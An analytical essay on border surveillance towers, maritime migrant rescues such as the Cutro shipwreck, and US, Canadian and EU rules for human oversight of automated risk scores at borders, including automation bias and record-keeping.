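In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published a 15-month investigation of deaths near the American towers. *How we made the first comprehensive map of deaths* (2026) explains the method. The journalists combined records from humanitarian groups with new ones from more than a dozen agencies, including over 4,000 pages from sheriffs in 14 Texas counties. After dropping cases with no precise location, they had nearly 4,000 places where someone had found human remains since 2015.

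They compared these places with EFF's database of nearly 600 towers. They checked each tower's position on satellite images and used older images to estimate whether it was already standing when the person died. A medical examiner helped them estimate times of death from descriptions of the bodies. They also used terrain maps to estimate whether a hill would have blocked the camera's view.

O'Donnell and Guo report that more than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died near the newer autonomous towers that the defence company Anduril has built since 2021. The deaths were spread across nearly two-thirds of the towers, so a few badly placed towers can't account for them, and most of the deaths did not happen in blind spots.

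One of the dead was José Morales Bernal, who crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He was within range of three Anduril towers, but landfill employees spotted him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower. If that tower's camera missed him, low image resolution is unlikely to be the reason at such a short distance. The camera may have been pointing elsewhere, or something may have hidden him.

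Current and former agents and officials told O'Donnell and Guo that some towers did not pick up crossings at all, that algorithms sometimes classified groups of people as cattle, and that alerts sometimes arrived when too few agents were available to respond. These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but they don't show which is most common.

The failures are also connected, because settings that miss fewer people can produce more false alerts than agents have time to check. Suppose that 20 groups of people and 1,000 cattle pass a set of towers in a day. With strict settings, the software sends alerts for 16 of the groups and 10 cattle, and agents have time to check all 26. If an engineer loosens the settings to miss fewer people, the software sends alerts for 19 groups and 60 cattle. If agents can still check only about 30 alerts and choose them at random, they will reach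 about seven groups instead of 16. The new settings would help only if operators could rule out most of the cattle from the pictures before anyone drove out.

### Why a death within range does not prove a missed detection

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower doesn't mean the tower missed a detection. The second point is correct. A tower may have been broken or facing the wrong way. It may have sent an alert that an operator dismissed or that nobody had time to answer. Agents may have gone out and failed to find the person. In each of these cases nobody reached the person in time, and a better detection algorithm would not have changed that.

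The advertised range is a rough measure too. If haze or rough ground cut a tower's range to 70% of what is advertised, the tower would cover only about half the advertised area (0.7² = 0.49). Some of the deaths inside the circle on the map would then be outside the area the tower could watch.

The share of deaths within range is also a poor measure of how well the towers work. Slightly more than a quarter of the cases analysed were within range, but the Border Patrol presumably puts towers where many people cross, so there would probably be many deaths nearby even if the towers detected almost everyone. Judging the towers would require knowing how many people walked through the same areas and how many of them the agency found alive. A hundred deaths would suggest that the towers work better if 100,000 people had walked through than if 5,000 had.

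*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes a case that shows how hard it is to find out what went wrong. Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, crossed the border near San Diego on 14 September 2025, sending voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. That afternoon she told them that she could not go on. Her remains were collected about two weeks later. An older General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away on the other side of a hill.

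The hill could explain why the newer tower did not see her. The older one may have been broken, as 30% of the older-style towers were, according to an internal memo NBC News obtained in October 2024. The Border Patrol did not answer questions about whether it was working. Perlmutter reports at least 138 cases over four years in which people found remains within range of a tower. Terrain analysis suggests that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the spots, so hills are a poor general explanation, but the analysis doesn't show whether the cameras were on.

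CBP knows which towers were working and what alerts they sent, so it could settle many of these questions. But it doesn't publish the alerts around a death, and *4 ways to address the failures we found along the US border's "virtual wall"* (2026) reports that the agency typically deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. No rule requires a review when someone dies near a tower. In Gómez Hernández's case, the agency would have had roughly two weeks to save the footage after her remains were collected. When a body lies undiscovered for months, CBP has probably deleted the footage before anyone knows to look for it.

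Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, replied to O'Donnell and Guo. She described how the towers are meant to work and said the agency evaluates them on detection, how well it coordinates its response, agents' safety and "mission outcomes". Her description doesn't explain what happened near Morales Bernal or anyone else, and the journalists write that neither CBP nor Anduril addressed the substance of their detailed questions.

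Days after the investigation appeared, MIT Technology Review reported that Delia Ramirez, a Democratic member of the House Homeland Security Committee, planned a bill to end the tower programme on the grounds that the towers "just don't work". The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows that the towers often fail to prevent deaths nearby but can't show how many people agents found alive because of an alert.

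The count may also leave out some deaths that the towers contributed to. It covers only the towers that EFF had located, and Perlmutter reports that some migrants took longer and more dangerous routes as surveillance expanded. If someone walks an extra day to avoid a tower and dies 20 miles from it, the total doesn't include that death. So the number of deaths within range could overstate how often detection failed and still understate the harm the towers do.

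### What the auditors found

GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed the tower programme in its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June. GAO counted 803 towers in the field, though one line gives 830, probably a typo. CBP plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034.

The programme's three key performance requirements cover detection, availability and data transmission. The older towers meet all of them, and testing for future deployments has not begun. None of the requirements covers what agents do after an alert, so a tower can meet all three even if nobody investigates what it detects.

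CBP has run the programme since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets a DHS programme's cost, schedule and performance goals. Officials told GAO that funding changes and orders to buy particular towers had kept them from establishing one. They expected approval by January 2026. In October 2025 DHS decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its largest purchases, although officials said the department had revived at least part of the office by May 2026.

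Officials also told GAO that spare parts and new equipment had made the older towers available more of the time since February 2025, so the 30% in the leaked memo is a doubtful guide to how many are broken now. But the officials said maintaining the towers will take more money than they have planned for, so the problem could return.

The expansion would nearly triple the number of towers and could increase the number of alerts faster than the number of agents. Officials said that the 1,497 new towers would go to coastal and maritime areas, so agents in the desert may notice the upgrades to existing towers more. Those towers are also to become autonomous, so operators who now search the picture themselves would start receiving alerts. If an upgrade doubled the sightings in a sector where agents could already answer only half of them, they could then answer only a quarter.

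More detections could still help, because a dispatcher with ten alerts can send the only free patrol to the one that looks most urgent. But someone has to look for signs of distress and be allowed to put a rescue ahead of a likely arrest. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths, a humanitarian group that searches for missing migrants, told Perlmutter that people who need rescue "are not a priority". CBP would presumably disagree, but records of how dispatchers ranked simultaneous alerts would be better evidence than either side's claims.

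### One boat, many observers

At sea, the people who see a boat often belong to a different organisation from the people who can reach it. Dijstelbloem, van Reekum and Schinkel (2017) studied this in *Surveillance at Sea* through fieldwork in the Aegean and on the Greek islands of Chios and Lesbos. They argue that what officials see depends on what they have already done, and that the people on the boat also affect what officials see.

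In an invented example, a radar operator notices a faint echo that might be a wave. A patrol crew sails closer and sees a rubber boat through a thermal camera. An officer on shore connects it with a report of people leaving the Turkish coast and enters it as a suspected illegal crossing. Then the passengers see the patrol and wave, or the engine stops, and the crew starts treating the boat as a rescue. By then several people have helped produce the "situation" that appears in the records, so it would be misleading to say that the radar found it or that one officer decided it.

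The study is an interpretation of how surveillance works in one sea, so it doesn't measure how often officials change their minds about a boat. But it does suggest that if each person passes on only a conclusion, such as "suspected crossing", the next person may not hear the details that would have pointed to an emergency.

Officials have some legal guidance for this classification. Under the international convention on maritime search and rescue, a boat is in distress when there is reasonable certainty that people on it face grave and imminent danger and need immediate help. The convention also has two earlier phases, "uncertainty" and "alert", for when officials have doubts or fears about a boat's safety. Under a 2014 EU regulation, crews on Frontex sea operations must consider the boat's condition, the number of people aboard, the weather, and whether there is safety equipment. A boat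 can be in an emergency under the regulation even if no one has asked for help.

### The Cutro shipwreck

Late on 25 February 2023, a Frontex aircraft spotted a wooden boat, the *Summer Love*, about 40 nautical miles off Calabria in southern Italy. The boat had come from Turkey with roughly 180 people aboard. Frontex later said the crew could see one person on deck. The thermal camera picked up heat from the hatches, which suggested that many more people were below. The crew saw no life jackets, but the boat was floating well and moving steadily, and Frontex said there were no signs of distress. Frontex passed the sighting to the Italian authorities.

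Italian officers treated the boat as a law enforcement matter. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force that deals with smuggling and financial crime, sent two patrol boats to intercept it, but they turned back because of the rough sea. The coast guard, which had boats better suited to the weather, did not launch a rescue. At about four in the morning the *Summer Love* broke up in shallow water near Steccato di Cutro. At least 94 people died, including more than 30 children.

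Italian officials said afterwards that nobody had called for help and that Frontex had not reported an emergency. Frontex replied that national authorities are responsible for deciding whether to start a rescue. Both described real parts of the procedure. But the aircraft crew could report what they saw without declaring distress, and the officers on shore could take the lack of a declaration as reassurance.

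The officers had mixed information. The boat was floating well and holding its course, so it was not obviously sinking. But it was crowded, had no visible life jackets and was approaching the coast in worsening weather. That fits several factors in the EU regulation, and officers could have treated it as a case of uncertainty or alert without being sure that it was in distress. They should also have reassessed the danger when the patrol boats returned, because a sea too rough for the police was presumably dangerous for an overloaded wooden boat.

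This is easy to see after the wreck, and many boats like this one reach land safely. But officers could have had a strong reason to send a rescue vessel as a precaution even if they thought a disaster was unlikely. Suppose they believed that one in 50 such boats would break up and that half the people aboard would then drown. With 180 passengers, that is an average of almost two deaths per boat.

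The classification affected which service took charge and what kind of boat went out. A sharper thermal image might have given a better count of the people below deck, but the officers already had reason to think there were many.

In July 2025 a judge in Crotone ordered six Italian officers, four from the Guardia di Finanza and two from the coast guard, to stand trial for manslaughter and negligently causing a shipwreck, with the first hearing set for January 2026. The order means the judge thought there was a case to answer, but it doesn't establish that any of the six was guilty.

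### Frontex drones and Libyan interceptions

In the central Mediterranean, the main dispute is about whom Frontex alerts when it spots a boat. Frontex has flown a large surveillance drone from Malta since 2021, alongside crewed planes. When staff watching the video see a boat that may be in distress, they alert the rescue centres responsible for the area, which can include Libya's. The Libyan coast guard may then pick up the passengers and take them back to Libya.

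In *Airborne Complicity* (2022), Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, a research group that reconstructs deaths and abuses at borders, compared data on these flights with records of interceptions. They found that the Libyan coast guard tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew for longer, but found no meaningful effect on the death rate. They concluded that the flights mainly helped Libyan forces return people to abuse, and criticised Frontex for not routinely alerting nearby rescue ships run by charities.

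Flights and interceptions could rise together even if neither caused the other, because on calm days more boats leave Libya, aircraft can fly for longer and patrol boats can go further. A causal link is more plausible because the alerts reach the Libyan coast guard, and being told where a boat is almost certainly helps it. But researchers would need the times of individual sightings, messages and interceptions to work out how many boats the coast guard would have missed without Frontex.

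Frontex says its aerial surveillance saves lives and that it has to inform the responsible rescue centre when people are in danger. Some flights probably do save lives. An overcrowded rubber boat can sink within hours, and its passengers may be better off if a Libyan crew reaches them than if nobody does. The lack of a clear effect on the death rate is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because many deaths at sea go unrecorded and the rate varies a lot with the weather.

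If a charity's ship or a merchant vessel is closer than a Libyan patrol, Frontex can alert that ship too, and in urgent cases it can broadcast a distress message to every ship in the area. Rescue rules also require those in charge to get survivors to a place of safety. The UN refugee agency said in 2020 that Libya did not meet this standard, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in 2023 to believe that migrants there had suffered crimes against humanity.

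So Frontex and its critics can judge the same operation differently. Suppose a drone finds a boat with 60 people aboard, a Libyan patrol collects them all, and guards lock them up in Tripoli that evening. A tally of people brought off the water alive would show 60 lives saved. If a charity's ship was an hour away and nobody called it, that is what the critics object to.

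## Who is answerable for the final decision

After the Cutro shipwreck, Frontex and Italian officials could each point to a step that was the other's responsibility. A risk score can divide responsibility similarly, even in a routine search.

In an invented case, a woman drives up to a land crossing on her way to a wedding. The officer's screen shows a high risk score. Nothing in her answers bothers him, but he refers her for a search anyway, and his colleagues spend 50 minutes emptying the car. They find nothing, and she misses the ceremony.

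It isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. Most of the searches a useful tool prompts can end like this one. American and Canadian officers can search a car at the border without suspecting its driver of anything, so the search was probably lawful even if the score was wrong.

But someone may have made a mistake earlier. A clerk may have left an old record uncorrected, an engineer may have given a harmless habit too much weight, or a manager may have set the threshold too low. The officer can't see any of this, and the woman may not know there was a score.

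### The American "principal basis" test

The main American rule is a 2025 memo to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

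An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight, let people appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. A reviewer who had no part in developing the tool must check the assessment, and someone must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop using the tool, although their chief AI officers can waive individual duties.

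OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, and tracking private vehicles over time in public places. An agency can still take a tool off the list by explaining in writing that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the presence of an officer doesn't settle the question. But OMB gives no test for how much influence makes an output a principal basis. In the wedding case, the officer had no other reason to search, so the score seems to have been the principal basis.

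DHS has often used this exception. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 belonged to CBP and ICE. For most of them, DHS reasoned that the tool only supported a decision. DHS had made much the same argument under the Biden administration's earlier memo, Just Security reported.

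DHS's classifications are hard to reconcile. It counted a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water as high-impact, but not the Border Patrol's autonomous towers, which detect people in the desert. The Coast Guard tool was meant for rescue, which may explain the difference, but a person the software misses can die in the water or in the desert.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS's July update filled in most of the missing entries on safeguards and moved one airport security tool up to high-impact. But CBP downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about the tool's safeguards. ICE relabelled a number-plate tool as a pilot, though it had been operating since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum duties if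 they are limited in scale and duration and meet some other conditions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, said that once DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

If the woman's score came from a high-impact tool, someone at the agency would have signed to accept its risks. But the memo wouldn't require the officer to write down why he searched her. She might be able to appeal, though that wouldn't undo the search. She would benefit more if the agency corrected whatever had raised her score.

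DHS would owe her none of this if it had decided that the memo's duties did not cover the tool, or if staff had written every rule in the tool by hand. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules, so a targeting scenario could lead to the same 50 minutes without any of those duties.

### Canada's impact levels

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when a system only shows a score to an officer who makes the final decision. It also applies even if people wrote the system's rules, and it covers pilots that affect real people. The directive seems clearly to cover the Canada Border Services Agency's compliance indicator.

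The directive also doesn't cover national security systems, though the government asks departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. It doesn't cover systems from before April 2020 either, unless a department has significantly changed them.

The department answers a questionnaire about its own system, and the score sets one of four impact levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government proposed amending in 2024, attaches these requirements to them:

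| Level | Likely effects on people | Who may make the final decision | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software alone | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software alone | Written documentation |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | Documentation and courses |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |

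A 50-minute delay is brief, and a department would probably call it reversible, even though the woman can't get the ceremony back. That suggests Level I or II, where the directive doesn't require a person to make the decision. If CBSA's indicator were at one of those levels, the agency's promise that an officer decides would go beyond the directive's minimum. The level could be higher if the score sent her to secondary examination on every trip, because the effects would then be ongoing. A department that judges its tool by a single search may choose too low a level.

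The directive does more than the American memo to ensure record-keeping. The department has to document the system's decisions, monitor their outcomes and publish its impact assessment. But a record of the system's decisions could show the woman's score and referral without showing what the officer thought of her answers.

The department must post a plain-language notice wherever it deals with the public, including in person, for systems rated above Level I. CBSA hasn't disclosed which six crossings use the indicator, so a driver can't easily tell whether it scored her. A general notice might satisfy the directive but wouldn't help her much.

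At its higher levels, the directive requires departments to explain a decision that denies someone a service or involves regulatory action, but it's debatable whether a search that finds nothing counts. Departments must also tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision, though the directive doesn't create new ones. A traveller who suspected discrimination would struggle to find evidence, because CBSA blacked out the rates at which officers referred air travellers from each continent.

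Canada is the clearest about who is responsible. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible unless the head of the department names someone else. That person must answer for the testing, notices and training, but not for compensating travellers who miss an event.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if border authorities use it to assess the risk posed by someone entering a member state. It also covers software they use to detect, recognise or identify people, except when checking travel documents. A camera system that labels a shape as a person would probably count as high-risk, whereas DHS treats its towers in the opposite way.

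The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, but never those that profile people. An agency would therefore struggle to exempt a traveller score by arguing that it only supports the officer's decision. It might have a better argument if the tool looked only for undeclared goods. The Act's examples of border risks are security, irregular migration and health, and its preamble says that customs authorities' administrative tools are not law enforcement systems.

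The designer of a high-risk system has to make human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The agency has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making officers aware of automation bias may not help much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on the bias in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They found it in teams as well as individuals.

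Another of the Act's safeguards applies when software identifies a person at a distance by their face or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 20% of false matches and they worked independently, only 4% would get through. If the second usually agreed with the first, the figure would stay close to 20%.

EU or national law can drop the two-person rule for border control, migration, asylum and policing if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception would not affect the woman on her way to the wedding, because the rule covers biometric identification, not risk scores. The exception could matter a great deal to someone whom a camera mistakes for a wanted person.

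None of these duties binds a border agency yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for border systems and the other uses on the same list. The 2024 text of the Act also gave AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if they were already in service by August 2027.

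In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities screening air passengers can't use self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review, and that a person must examine each match. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The second ruling suggests that the rules on automated decisions can still apply when an officer makes the final decision, although border searches often come under separate policing laws.

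If the wedding trip took place in 2028 and the Act covered the tool, the system would have to log its own operation, and the agency would normally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs would show the score but not necessarily the officer's reasons. The agency would generally have to tell the woman that a high-risk system had contributed to the decision, with exceptions for law enforcement. She could ask for an explanation of the system's role if the search affected her significantly enough, but 50 minutes might not meet that threshold. Agencies register border systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, so she would have little information to help her challenge the tool itself.

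### Officer, agency or designer?

All three rules place their duties mainly on organisations and senior officials, which seems right for an error like this one. The officer can't reasonably answer for a threshold he didn't choose or a record he couldn't open, but he should answer for what he could have known. If the woman had shown him an invitation that explained her route and he had ignored it, the fault would be partly his.

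The agency should answer for faults in the tool and for how little time it gave the officer to decide. If it bought the tool, the designer should answer for faults the agency couldn't have found by testing it. In practice, the agency and the designer can easily dispute who is responsible. When asked about deaths near its towers, Anduril replied that CBP operates them. CBSA built its indicator in-house, so it can't blame a supplier.

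Katie Schwarzmann, a British lawyer who represents migrants, argues in *The Computer Says So* (2024) that governments should replace the term "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making", because people are involved at every stage. None of her clients had been notified that an automated tool was used in their case. She recommends a right to appeal at every stage where a tool is involved. This could work for a visa application that takes months, but a border search is over before anyone could hear an appeal. A traveller who is stopped on every trip needs a way to find and correct the cause.

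More reviewers don't help if they all share a mistaken assumption, as the lawyers and judges in the English small-boat trials did about the law. To address this problem, Green proposes that an agency should first show that its oversight works. Several changes to an officer's routine might help an agency show this, though few have been tried at a border.

### Recording the officer's view first

If an officer has to choose "refer" or "release" before the risk score appears, the score can't influence that initial choice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. As a group, the designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Unlike border officers, the participants were making decisions about food and had no queue waiting.

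At a border, the officer would have to record a view of every traveller, because asking only about flagged drivers would reveal the flag. At three seconds each, doing this for the 42 million people who entered Canada by road in 2025 would take 35,000 hours, slightly more than CBSA hopes to save each year by having travellers send their details ahead. Asking about a random tenth of travellers would take 3,500 hours and be enough to measure how often the score changes officers' minds, but it would protect only the travellers in the sample.

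Another risk is that officers would defend their first impression once they had recorded it. The Polish guards who searched the BMW kept to theirs even though they had no form to record it on.

### Logging reasons

A log of overrides takes little effort to keep and makes other checks possible. Researchers could study ICE's decisions in such detail only because officers had to record whether they agreed with the tool. CBSA kept less detailed records of manual targeting, so NSIRA could not do the same.

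ICE's paperwork could push officers towards the tool. An agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason whether the officer refers a flagged traveller or releases them. At a crossing where the tool flags 575 of every 10,000 travellers, writing each reason for 20 seconds would take about 3.2 hours per 10,000 travellers. Officers might start pasting in the same phrase, so a supervisor would have to read some of the entries.

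Whether officers rely less on the tool when they have to give reasons probably depends on what they have to answer for. If supervisors ask questions only after an officer releases a smuggler, having to log their reasons will mostly encourage officers to search more.

### Searching some people at random

Random searches would show whom a tool misses, and a Canadian benefits system uses a similar check. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, staff manually review a random selection of claims for which the system predicts no change in benefits.

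Checking a claim on paper is much less intrusive than emptying a car. If 20 of every 9,425 unflagged travellers carry contraband, officers would have to search about 4,700 to expect ten finds. At 20 minutes per search, that would take nearly 1,600 hours and still give only a rough estimate. A large agency could spread the searches over a year and many crossings, but a small one might never learn much.

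Almost all of those 4,700 people would be innocent. The agency would be inconveniencing them partly to protect other innocent people from a bad score. That is defensible if the agency publishes the results and uses them, but harder to defend if nobody compares the search results with the scores.

### Stating how uncertain a score is

ICE used a "Hurricane Score" from one to five to rate how likely people were to abscond, and retired it in 2026, FedScoop reports. An officer can learn very little from a four on such a scale, or from a label like "high risk", unless someone has worked out how many people with that rating abscond.

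A screen could instead show the officer that about 14% of drivers with this score were carrying contraband, compared with 1% of all drivers. The officer could then weigh the woman's answers against the score. If honest travellers are four times as likely as smugglers to give such a convincing account, the chance that she is carrying any falls from 14% to about 4%.

The evidence here is indirect. Pennsylvania judges ignored a risk tool that gave them almost no information, but English police who could see how their software had calculated a score questioned it. Neither case shows that border officers would use a percentage well. Some might dismiss 14% as useless, so they would need to see the 1% too. The agency would also have to record the results of searches to keep the figures up to date.

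### Time and training

Training is the easiest of these measures to promise. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, there is little reason to expect much from a course that warns officers about automation bias. Practice with flags that trainers know are wrong might help more, because officers would see how convincing a mistake can look, but an agency should test that too.

Time probably matters more. In its 2025 guidance on automated decisions, the Dutch data protection authority expects a human reviewer to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An officer with 45 seconds can't do that for a traveller with a complicated trip.

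Questioning every flagged driver for two extra minutes would take about 19 hours per 10,000 travellers at the invented crossing. If the extra questions let officers clear 60% of the honest flagged drivers and only 10% of the flagged smugglers, officers would avoid 305 searches, or about 254 hours at 50 minutes each, but they would also release eight smugglers.
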